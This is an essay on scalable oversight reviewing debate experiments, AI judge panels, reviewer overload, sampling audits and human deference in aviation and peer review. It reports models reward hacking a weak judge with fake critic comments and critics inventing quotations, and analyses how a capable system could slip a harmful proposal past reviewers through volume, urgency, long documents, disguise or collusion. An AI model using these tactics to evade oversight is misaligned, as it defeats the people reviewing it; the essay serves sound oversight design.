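Early experiments, reviewed by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, suggested that debate helps most when the judge can't see the evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped weaker judges, and it helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found that without hidden information, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone. So debate may have helped the earlier judges mainly because the debaters quoted facts to them.

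In a study by Carro and colleagues, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten little-known scientific and technical developments, with no secret source to draw on. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each debater made three statements of up to 100 words, and each participant judged one claim before and after reading. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

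After debate, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, one copy of the model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, and participants could ask it questions. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet they became more confident.

The gain is less impressive than it looks because there were only two options, so people in the debate group could have gone from 41.3% to 50% by tossing a coin. The percentages imply about 92 people in that group and 80 in the consultancy group. With so few people, chance could explain why the debate group finished nine points ahead, although its improvement from its own starting point was statistically significant. Confidence after the debate was informative. Of the judgements made with confidence of 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but these were only about 28% of all judgements.

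Another experiment tested how easily a debater can influence people through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people decide which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early framing meant to anchor the reader. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect, but none of the four had a significant effect by itself. The average may also overstate the effect in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only versions that had swayed at least one AI judge.

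People were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a larger difference than any of the techniques made. But there were only four mystery stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so some of the difference may be because two of the stories were easier.

Carro and colleagues also tried AI models as judges. The following results are for models that used their own knowledge, without any assigned beliefs.

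| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, had the lowest starting score in the table. It was right nearly three-quarters of the time before it read the debate and slightly less than half the time afterwards. So a judge can be too weak to benefit from debate, even when the debaters are perfectly matched.

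Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. This could happen even if the false arguments were no more convincing than the true ones, because a judge that starts out mostly right has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Suppose the judge switches its answer for one in five advocates who contradict it, whether or not they are right. In 1,000 cases, with half the advocates arguing for the false statement, it would lose about 84 right answers and correct about 16 wrong ones. Its accuracy would fall to 77.6%, close to the actual result. A would have the same effect on B if B deferred to A equally often whether A was right or wrong.

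In most of the other runs with AI judges, the researchers used prompts to give half the judges a false belief. When Claude Sonnet 4 had a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%, while consultancy raised it from 11% to 21%. When it had a true belief, debate raised its accuracy slightly, while consultancy lowered it from 92% to 75%. Hearing a single advocate seems to have made the judge more willing to change its mind in either direction, whereas a debate always gave it an argument for what it already believed.

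These results are hard to apply to real disagreement because the prompt told the judge to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than finding the arguments weak.

### Several judges of the same debate

A panel could have B, C, D and E all judge a debate between A and F. This worked fairly well with people. Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into majority votes, and the accuracy of these votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted the votes by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Groups gained nothing further by talking after the debate.

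AI judges did worse when they had to agree. Researchers put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on each panel, gave one or two of them a false belief, and required a joint verdict after the debate. Discussion lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Among panels where two of the three judges began with the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. When judges voted independently, accuracy went from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, a difference that could be chance.

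Being outnumbered seems to have influenced judges more than the arguments did. When the panel had to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. When agreement wasn't required, judges who were alone with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those alone with a wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time.

Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models did better, with discussion raising their members' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Judges in the minority were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. But the researchers had also given these judges different personal backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the mix of models made the difference. The judges in all these panels had assigned beliefs, so the results may exaggerate or understate how much real judges conform.

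### Checking a claim or taking the critic's word

Suppose F tells B, "The instruction sets no deadline for clearance." B can *verify* the claim by checking the instruction for a deadline, or accept it as *testimony*, reasoning that the instruction is probably dangerous because a capable system objected to it. B votes the same way in both cases, but if F had made the objection up, B would reject it only if it verified the claim.

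Accepting testimony from a critic is a form of deference. It doesn't solve a weak judge's original problem, because B now has to decide whether to defer to A or to F.

This difference may explain why debate helps some AI judges but not others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a problem and then argue for its solution. Another copy of the same model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers. For comparison, the same judge also evaluated solutions with only the solver arguing.

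The researchers scored the judges separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two scores, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. They also reviewed samples of written verdicts to see whether the judges had worked anything out for themselves. The table gives the results for all five pairs of models.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checks for itself, no critic | Judge checks for itself, with critic |
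|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two are too small to distinguish from zero. In the three pairs that gained, judges approved fewer wrong solutions, often because the critic gave them something specific to test, such as an input that made the program fail.

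In the other two pairs, the judges checked less once a critic had spoken, and least when they saw only the opening statements. In that format, adding a critic cut checking from 67% to 16% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61% to 25% for Qwen3-4B. These judges tended to summarise the disagreement without testing it.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to verify. Their data can't separate the effects of the two conditions. In the pairs that gained nothing, the critics were no better than the judges, so even careful checking might not have helped.

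In the pairs that gained, the judges ended up within three points of the critic's own score, so a judge that simply copied its critic would have done equally well. The high checking rates suggest that these judges did more than copy, but the critics were free to say what they believed, so the experiment couldn't show whether the judges would have caught a critic that lied.

A more cooperative procedure than debate led a judge to accept testimony almost every time. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared the two procedures using 620 hard questions on which two capable models had disagreed and one was right. In the debates, each model had to keep defending its answer. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the exact source of their disagreement, and either could change its mind. The judge, a weaker model, then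 gave the final answer.

The judges were right 62.1% of the time after the experts cooperated and 49.2% after they debated, compared with about 20% when judging alone. But the cooperating experts nearly always agreed, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of their 607 joint answers, even though more than a third of those answers were wrong. Always taking the better expert's first answer, without discussion or a judge, would have been right in 64.6% of cases.

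Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different strength for one pair of experts, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost by about three points with the stronger ones. Their explanation is that stronger judges can learn something from disagreement between experts, which cooperation removes.

They also assume that both experts are honest. If A and F talked until they agreed that the audit instruction was harmless, B would almost certainly sign. That would be fine if A and F had corrected each other's mistakes, but B couldn't tell whether they had done that, F had given in, or the two had colluded.

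### Advocates that train against their judge

In most of these experiments, the debaters had no chance to practise on their judge, but training would give them that chance. Developers often train a model by rewarding it when another model scores its answers highly, and the trained model may learn to exploit a weaker scorer's mistakes.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) documents this. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. Its only reward for the content of its answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and stayed fixed during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure what happened.

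When the model faced the judge alone, as in consultancy, it soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written as if the judge or a critic had made them. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The model's rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

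The researchers then added a critic, played by the same model, which gained whatever reward the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed linked to the correct answers for much longer. The best accuracy during training was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model directly on the correct answers. Accuracy then held up as training continued, which matters more than the extra two points because, in a field with no answer key, nobody would know when a model had passed its peak and begun to fool the judge.

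The critics also fooled the judge. In early runs without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left critics little room to explain subtle mistakes. When one version of the prompt told critics to confirm correct solutions, they often did so early in training but rarely later, because objecting earned them more reward.

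The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the critics invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Giving the solver a second turn raised accuracy considerably, to almost the level reached with the normal judge and no second turn, although the solvers used the extra turn partly to write in capital letters and accuse the critics.

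In preliminary tests, a critic that did not train alongside the solver fell behind, and the results were no better than with no critic. A critic with no length limit overwhelmed the judge. Both failures fit the theory's requirement that the debaters be well matched, though Kenton and colleagues don't have a full explanation for either.

Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training raised accuracy but the critics increasingly exploited the judge. They think the results differed because Wells's team used easier problems and restricted the model's reasoning. Until someone tests this explanation, it is hard to know how often debate training protects a weak judge.

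### Why debate helps some judges and misleads others

In the clearest successes, the critic gave the judge a fact or test that the judge lacked and could use, such as a passage from a hidden text or an input that broke a program. Liu and colleagues' detective stories fit this pattern. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, and more careful readers may simply have preferred physical evidence.

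The failures have more than one cause. Gemma and Claude Sonnet 4 already knew many of the answers, so arguments could mislead them more often than help them. Carro and colleagues think this is why their AI judges gained less than Khan and colleagues' judges, which could not have known the answers in advance. In the two pairs without a gain, the judges had critics no better than themselves, and they also stopped checking. If a judge is too limited to reason, a lying critic can succeed even with a false quotation that anyone could disprove by reading the original.

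Extra rounds of argument seem to help only in some of these situations. Elasky and colleagues found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement and that replies added nothing, but their critics had not learned to lie, so replies had little to correct. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a reply helped the weakened judge but not the normal one. B may need only one objection from F if F is honest, but B also needs to hear from A if F has learned to win by bluffing.

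The size of the capability gap does not alone determine how well debate works. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but not much weaker. That would fit the results for Gemma, but it fits less well with those for their human judges, who were probably furthest behind Claude Opus 4.5 and still improved. However, people differ from small language models in many ways besides skill. Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap directly, and they call their explanation tentative.

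The panel's question is a harder test than any of these, because mathematics, code and detective stories have right answers. A debate between A and F about the missing deadline could still end as the theory intends. If F says there is no deadline, A has to point to one, and B can read the sentence. But if A argues that better privacy is worth some loss of scrutiny, A and F could argue for as many rounds as B allows without reaching a claim that B can check. B would then have to choose between two capable advocates on their arguments alone, and style and speaking order could easily decide the outcome.

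## Reviewers overtaken by speed and volume

If A sends the panel a thousand proposals in a week, or needs an answer within the hour, the reviewers may approve nearly all of them without being persuaded that they should. B may approve some without reading them. This could happen even to reviewers as skilled as A.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how an overloaded superior loses control. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over the decision. A minister who signs whatever the department drafts keeps formal authority, but the department has real authority.

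In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. The possible projects look alike at first and some would cause large losses, so neither party would choose one without more information. Each decides how hard to investigate, and more effort raises the chance of learning what every project is worth. That chance is E for the superior and e for the subordinate. A party whose investigation fails learns nothing.

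If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite. It is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how well their interests match and is at most 1. She accepts it, because even a poor match is better than no project. Her expected payoff is

payoff = E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − cost of her effort

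Investigating gains her little if she would probably have got a decent project anyway. She stops when

marginal cost of effort = (1 − αe) × B

Suppose α is 0.8, the subordinate is informed 95% of the time, and the supervisor's effort E costs her B × E² ÷ 2, which makes the marginal cost B × E. She then chooses an E of 24%, compared with 60% if the subordinate were informed only half the time. So she checks a more capable subordinate less, even when she has time.

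Now suppose she oversees ten such subordinates and her costs depend on her total effort. The ten probabilities must add up to 24%, so each is 2.4%. With one subordinate she accepts his proposal 72% of the time, and with ten she accepts each one's proposal 93% of the time, even though her formal authority hasn't changed.

Subordinates also work harder and show more initiative if their superior is unlikely to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole therefore conclude that a firm does best when superiors are somewhat overloaded, because they are then too busy to interfere.

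Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, a project loses value while the superior investigates, so she looks for a while and then approves it. The shorter the project's useful life, the sooner she stops, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she doesn't look at all. A subordinate with a project she would dislike might gain by proposing it late, though the lateness could make her suspicious. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only after a document is finished usually have to accept it.

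### Where the panel differs from the model

| In the model | On the audit panel | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | B, C, D and E | They can refuse A's proposal but not substitute their own |
| Subordinate | A | A may not need freedom from checks as a reason to work |
| E, the superior's chance of being informed | Share of proposals the reviewers examine closely | A weak reviewer may study a proposal and still not understand it |
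| α, the match of interests | How well A's proposals serve collective human control | α could be negative |
| Cost of effort | Computing time | Whoever pays for the panel sets the limit |

The possibility of a negative α matters most. The superior approves projects she hasn't checked only because a poor project is better for her than none, and Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a note that their result depends on this. If one of the possible projects would harm her, she could refuse to approve anything until the subordinate gave her verifiable evidence that his proposal was a different one. B is in that position, because refusing the audit instruction leaves the reports going to the legislature as before, while approving it could hide them. Lack of time is therefore a poor reason for B to approve.

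Four reviewers may help less than they seem to. Aghion and Tirole consider several superiors who share the benefit of a good project equally, so each is tempted to leave the investigating to the others. With the costs assumed above, four superiors would each choose an E of about 5%, and the chance that at least one is informed would be 19%, compared with 24% for a single superior. The result reverses if each can investigate up to a fixed limit at no cost, which may be closer to the situation of AI reviewers with a set computing budget.

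### Examining a sample

Suppose the reviewers have time to examine 50 of A's 1,000 proposals closely, chosen at random, and skim the rest. They catch 80% of the harmful proposals they examine and 10% of those they skim. Their overall chance of catching a harmful proposal is

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5%

If A makes ten harmful proposals and the reviewers catch or miss each one independently, they catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.865¹⁰, or about 77%. But if A makes only one, that proposal passes 86.5% of the time.

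| Proposals examined closely | Chance of catching a single harmful one | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 13.5% | 77% |
| 200 | 24% | 94% |
| 500 | 45% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 80% | over 99.9% |

Sampling can therefore expose a system that misbehaves repeatedly, but it gives little protection against a single irreversible act. A system that keeps misbehaving would still get about six harmful proposals through, on average, before the reviewers caught one. The figures for ten are also optimistic if A disguises all ten in the same way, because a reviewer that misses one will probably miss the others.

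Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply the same kind of calculation to audits of whether people understand the AI research they are responsible for. Because AI now writes much of the code, they want independent auditors to select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them. If a quarter of the work would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random audits are a reasonable way to detect a general loss of understanding, which is their aim, but if only one item in 1,000 were bad, 90 audits would have a 9% chance of including it.

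For rarer failures, Bodkin and colleagues would look for warning signs rather than choose at random. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses a similar policy, in which a weaker checker accepts the clearly good answers, rejects the clearly bad ones and passes the doubtful ones to a stronger checker. This makes better use of the stronger checker's time if the weaker checker's scores are informative. But A could make its one harmful proposal look routine, so the panel would still need to examine a random sample of routine-looking proposals.

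### Silence as approval or as refusal

If reviewers run out of time, there has to be a rule for the proposals they haven't answered. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 proposals are harmful and the reviewers leave 950 unread at the deadline. About 902 of those are good and 48 are harmful. Treating silence as approval lets all 48 harmful ones go ahead, while treating it as refusal delays the 902 good ones. Refusal does less harm overall if approving a harmful proposal is more than 19 times as bad as delaying a good one.

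The rules also give A different incentives. If silence means approval, A can get a bad proposal through by burying it among hundreds of others. Flooding the panel mostly delays A's own work if silence means refusal, but a growing backlog would put pressure on B to sign without reading. Under that rule, any reviewer could also block a proposal without giving a reason, just by not responding.

Bodkin and colleagues treat a missed deadline for the audit meeting as a refusal. The work goes on hold, under the same restrictions as if it had failed, until the meeting happens. Aghion and Tirole describe a compromise in which the subordinate may start without approval and the superior can stop the project later at some cost. She does so only if letting it continue would cause a loss greater than that cost. This would suit a new filing system, but not an order to destroy records.

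Refusal isn't always the safer default. The audit instruction is dangerous because its clearance step has no deadline, so the office can block a report by not answering. A two-week deadline would help only if the report then went to the legislature automatically. On the panel, silence should count as refusal, so that the old rules stay in force if B says nothing. In both cases the default should preserve people's ability to see the audits.

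### A company whose reviewers fell behind

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A *pull request* is a proposed change to code, and merging adds it to the shared code. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

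The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped partly by having people review more, but mostly by shifting review to automation, so the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
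| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Near the end of the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically. Nothing suggests that the AI tools had persuaded anyone or that the reviewers were less skilled than the tools.

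He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The fall at least shows that the company didn't start merging everything, but an overall approval rate can't show whether review has become a formality. Some pull requests may also have gone unmerged because their authors abandoned them.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which is better evidence because code that breaks a product usually has to be undone. Developers also opened more bug fixes in the week after merging AI-written code, but they opened more new features by almost the same amount. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that they could miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. If the panel wrongly let an office withhold audits, there might be even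 fewer signs of the mistake, because people can't object to the withholding of a report they don't know exists.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar change in open-source AI projects. Another person still reviewed about 80% of ordinary contributors' pull requests without detectable AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate, and to 36% for pull requests with AI use. Better code could explain part of the fall, which a count of completed reviews would not have shown. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review.

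### AI reviewers and large changes

AI reviewers don't get tired, and a government can run more of them when work piles up. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested ten models on 1,000 past changes to open-source code, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. Each of its reviews took about ten minutes and cost $2.97.

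Bugs were harder to find in larger changes. An increase of one standard deviation in size (measured on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of finding the bug by 0.591, which would lower a 72% detection rate to about 60%. Bugs were also harder to find in changes that mixed several kinds of file. Those visible in the changed lines were much easier to find than those that required knowledge of the rest of the project. On 800 further tasks from a large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Some reviewers also accepted misleading descriptions of what a change did.

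These reviewers worked on one change at a time, so the test measured the effect of long inputs, not of a backlog. The results suggest that A could weaken B's review with a single long proposal, and that forty pages may be enough to do so.

### Many cheap copies

Weaker models are often much cheaper, so a panel might make up for their lower skill by using more of them. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved 78% of Opus 5's performance at 21% of the cost, so five Luna reviews cost about as much as one from Opus 5. If Luna finds 56% of bugs and the five reviews miss bugs independently, together they would find 98%. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) cites an earlier proposal by Verga and colleagues for a panel of varied smaller judges, which would be cheaper than one strong judge and less biased towards its members' own answers.

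The calculation fails because copies tend to miss the same bugs. Yang and colleagues found that using several agents improved detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost, while prompting a single agent to explore more improved it by 5.8% at 1.10 times the cost. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a third of 11,015 wrong mathematics answers were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges, so a majority vote would have passed them.

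Adding checkers from different models helps more than adding copies of the same one. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) found that on close votes, where one more verdict could change the result, adding a checker from a different model raised accuracy by 21 to 24 percentage points. Adding one from the same source raised it by 0 to 3 points, which could be chance. *VStress* (2026) reports that five calls to one checker did worse than five calls to checkers whose errors were less related.

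Even varied checkers miss some errors. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated four checkers with separate blind spots, where any one checker could reject an answer. Together, the checkers reduced the share of blind-spot errors that got through from 76% to 40%, but required four times as many calls. Fully independent checkers would have reduced it to about 24%.

Copies of B are more useful if they divide the work instead of voting on the same proposal. Twenty copies, each examining 50 proposals, could examine all 1,000 closely. A harmful proposal would then pass 20% of the time instead of 86.5%. This solves the problem of volume as long as the government can add reviewers as fast as A adds proposals.

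Dividing the proposals among copies of B doesn't make B any better at judging each one. If A's one harmful proposal contains a flaw that B can't detect, every copy of B will miss it. Dividing the work can also hide a harm that comes from several proposals together. For example, proposal 12 might let the office clear audit reports within two weeks, and proposal 700 might allow any office to suspend its own deadlines, but the copy that reads one may never see the other.

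## How people defer to experts

People have long had to check the work of others who know more than they do. Some defer to rank or fame, while others give too little weight to a better judge. Both habits would matter on the audit panel, where B, C, D and E could sign whatever A writes or make too little use of what A knows.

### First officers and captains

An airliner's captain has the final say, but the first officer is also a qualified pilot, and the two commonly take turns flying. Whoever isn't flying has to watch the other and point out mistakes. In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied how this check fails. The review covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions were a cause or contributing factor.

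The crews made 302 errors. Seventy of these were failures to notice or challenge a colleague's mistake, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. First officers made 54 of the 70. In 53 cases, the NTSB had named the unchallenged mistake as a cause of the accident.

These figures don't show how often first officers fail to challenge captains. Even if first officers caught 99 of every 100 dangerous mistakes, most accidents would come from the one they missed, so nearly every accident report would contain a failure to challenge. The investigators also couldn't tell whether a first officer had overlooked a mistake or had noticed it and kept quiet. On the panel, B's silence could likewise mean that it can't find A's errors or that it defers to A.

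It is more informative to compare different kinds of mistake:

| Kind of mistake | Number made | Known to have gone unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decisions | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Handling the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedures, such as checklists | 73 | 11 | 15% |

The true shares may be higher, because some cases had too little evidence to record a failure to challenge. Still, the difference between tactical decisions and procedures is large. If the captain forgets to switch on equipment, the first officer can point to the switch. Telling the captain to abandon a landing means questioning the captain's judgement, and the NTSB suggests that a first officer may fear it will look like a challenge to the captain's authority.

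Of the 28 unchallenged tactical mistakes, 20 were failures to act. These are hard to challenge because there may be no moment when the first officer has to speak, and the captain might still act in the next few seconds. The missing deadline in the audit instruction is also an omission. B has more time than a first officer and can reread the text, but it still has to think to look for something that isn't there.

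The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights. This may be because captains fly the harder legs themselves, but the captain was also flying in 13 of the 15 accidents that the NTSB considered least affected by this kind of bias. This would be expected if first officers correct captains less often than captains correct first officers. However, the NTSB drew no conclusion from it, and 15 accidents is a very small sample.

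### Warnings that nobody acted on

*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) used transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018 to test whether accidents happen because junior pilots keep quiet. In all but two, someone in the crew had raised a hazard before the crash. On average, about 14% of the crew's turns to speak raised one.

This is compatible with the NTSB's findings because the NTSB asked whether anyone had challenged a particular mistake, while Noort and colleagues counted any mention of a danger by any crew member, including the captain. In their study, a first officer who mentioned the weather but not the captain's speed would count as having spoken up.

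In 33 of the accidents, other crew members repeatedly ignored or rejected warnings. On one flight, the flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was flying too slowly, but the rest of the crew was busy looking for a strobe light before landing. The aircraft stalled and crashed. In 82 other accidents, the crew responded well to every warning but the aircraft still crashed, sometimes because the warning came too late or because nothing could be done about the fault.

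Crews raised fewer hazards if their colleagues had listened badly, although this explained only about 4% of the variation. Junior crew members were also about 1.5 times less likely to speak up if their airline's national culture scored 50 points higher, about half the scale, on an index of how readily a society accepts inequalities of power.

Noort and colleagues also report that crews listened less to junior members than to captains. The test statistic for this result is far too small for the significance level printed beside it, so at least one of the two numbers must be a misprint. The study has no data from normal flights or near misses, where a warning may have prevented an accident.

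A first officer can warn a captain but usually can't stop the captain from continuing. A weaker AI reviewer has more power than a first officer if the panel can't act without its approval. If the most capable system needs only a majority, it could ignore the reviewer's warning as easily as a captain can ignore a first officer's.

### Training crews to challenge each other

In the early 1980s, airlines responded by beginning to use *crew resource management*, which trains junior pilots to question decisions and captains to listen. The training is popular, but its effect on safety is much harder to establish.

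*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 evaluations in aviation and other industries. It found mixed results for learning and behaviour, and could not determine whether the training improved safety.

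O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, studied the US Navy's crew resource management training. Of 51,570 survey responses from naval aviators, about 83% agreed that the training was improving performance and safety. This is weaker support than it seems, because 85% of the answers to all the survey's questions were equally positive. The researchers found no good evidence that the training affected the accident rate between 1997 and 2007. They had no untrained group for comparison, because every naval aviator has to take the training.

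The cockpit transcripts are also hard to interpret. Noort and colleagues had expected crews to raise more hazards after the training began in about 1981, but they raised fewer. The researchers suggest that captains had begun to listen better, so first officers no longer had to repeat themselves. The transcripts do show better listening after 1981, but the printed statistics for this result have the same problem. The drop could also have occurred because the training prevented the accidents in which crews would have spoken up most, removing those flights from the data.

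Even after training in crew resource management had spread, pilots did not always use it. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, examined 169 accidents involving major US airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots were partly responsible for about 30% of them, and in at least a third of those, they had not correctly applied the training's principles.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) proposed a more direct way to teach pilots to challenge each other. In a simulator, the flying pilot would sometimes make a mistake on purpose, so that the other pilot was certain to get practice in challenging one. The letter also quotes a warning from the US aviation regulator that attitudes tend to return to their old level without refresher training.

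Testers could likewise plant errors in A's assessments to measure B's behaviour instead of its stated attitude. A fixed model doesn't forget its training as a pilot might, but a new version could behave differently, so testers would have to repeat the exercise after every update.

### A manuscript with a famous name

Hiding A's name would help to show whether B defers to it. An experiment on *peer review*, in which researchers advise a journal on whether to publish a manuscript, did much the same with people. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real finance manuscript by two members of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had more than 54,000 citations, while Inoua, his former doctoral student, had 42.

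Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's and some saw no name:

| Author shown | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith, the laureate | 23% |
| Nobody | 48% |
| Inoua, the novice | 65% |

The reviewers all received the same manuscript. Compared with the anonymous version, Smith's name cut the odds of a recommendation to reject to about a third, and Inoua's name doubled them. According to *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*, a press report on the experiment, 821 researchers agreed to review the manuscript. Researchers were also more likely to accept the invitation if it named Smith.

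A reviewer who can't check every part of a manuscript may have good reason to trust a laureate more than an unknown author. But the editor can see the name too, and wants the reviewer to judge the manuscript. If the reviewer and the editor both give weight to the name, it counts twice in the decision. The same double counting happens if B adjusts its verdict towards A's before a weighted vote.

The experiment used a single manuscript with no agreed correct verdict, so it can't show whether Smith's reviewers were too lenient, Inoua's too harsh, or both. It also can't show how well reviewers tell good work from bad when names are hidden. Huber and colleagues conclude that hiding the names of both authors and reviewers is a minimum requirement for unbiased review.

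Language models may be less sensitive to status than these reviewers, since job titles had little effect in a test by Qu and colleagues. But they attached the titles to one-line answers, which are very different from a forty-page assessment by a model with a strong reputation.

The result for Inoua suggests that the panel should hide the names on objections as well as on proposals. Otherwise, C might dismiss a correct objection because B, one of the weaker systems, wrote it.

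### Groups that give their best member too little weight

The peer reviewers gave a famous author the benefit of the doubt, but people in small groups often give too little weight to a better judge. Bahrami's pairs did this when they gave each member's confidence equal weight.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, published in 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to estimate the dates of historical events. The participants then saw another person's estimate and could revise their own. They gave more weight to their own estimates than to the advice, and so gained less accuracy from it than they could have. One likely explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for an adviser's. The participants learned which advisers were good, but advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

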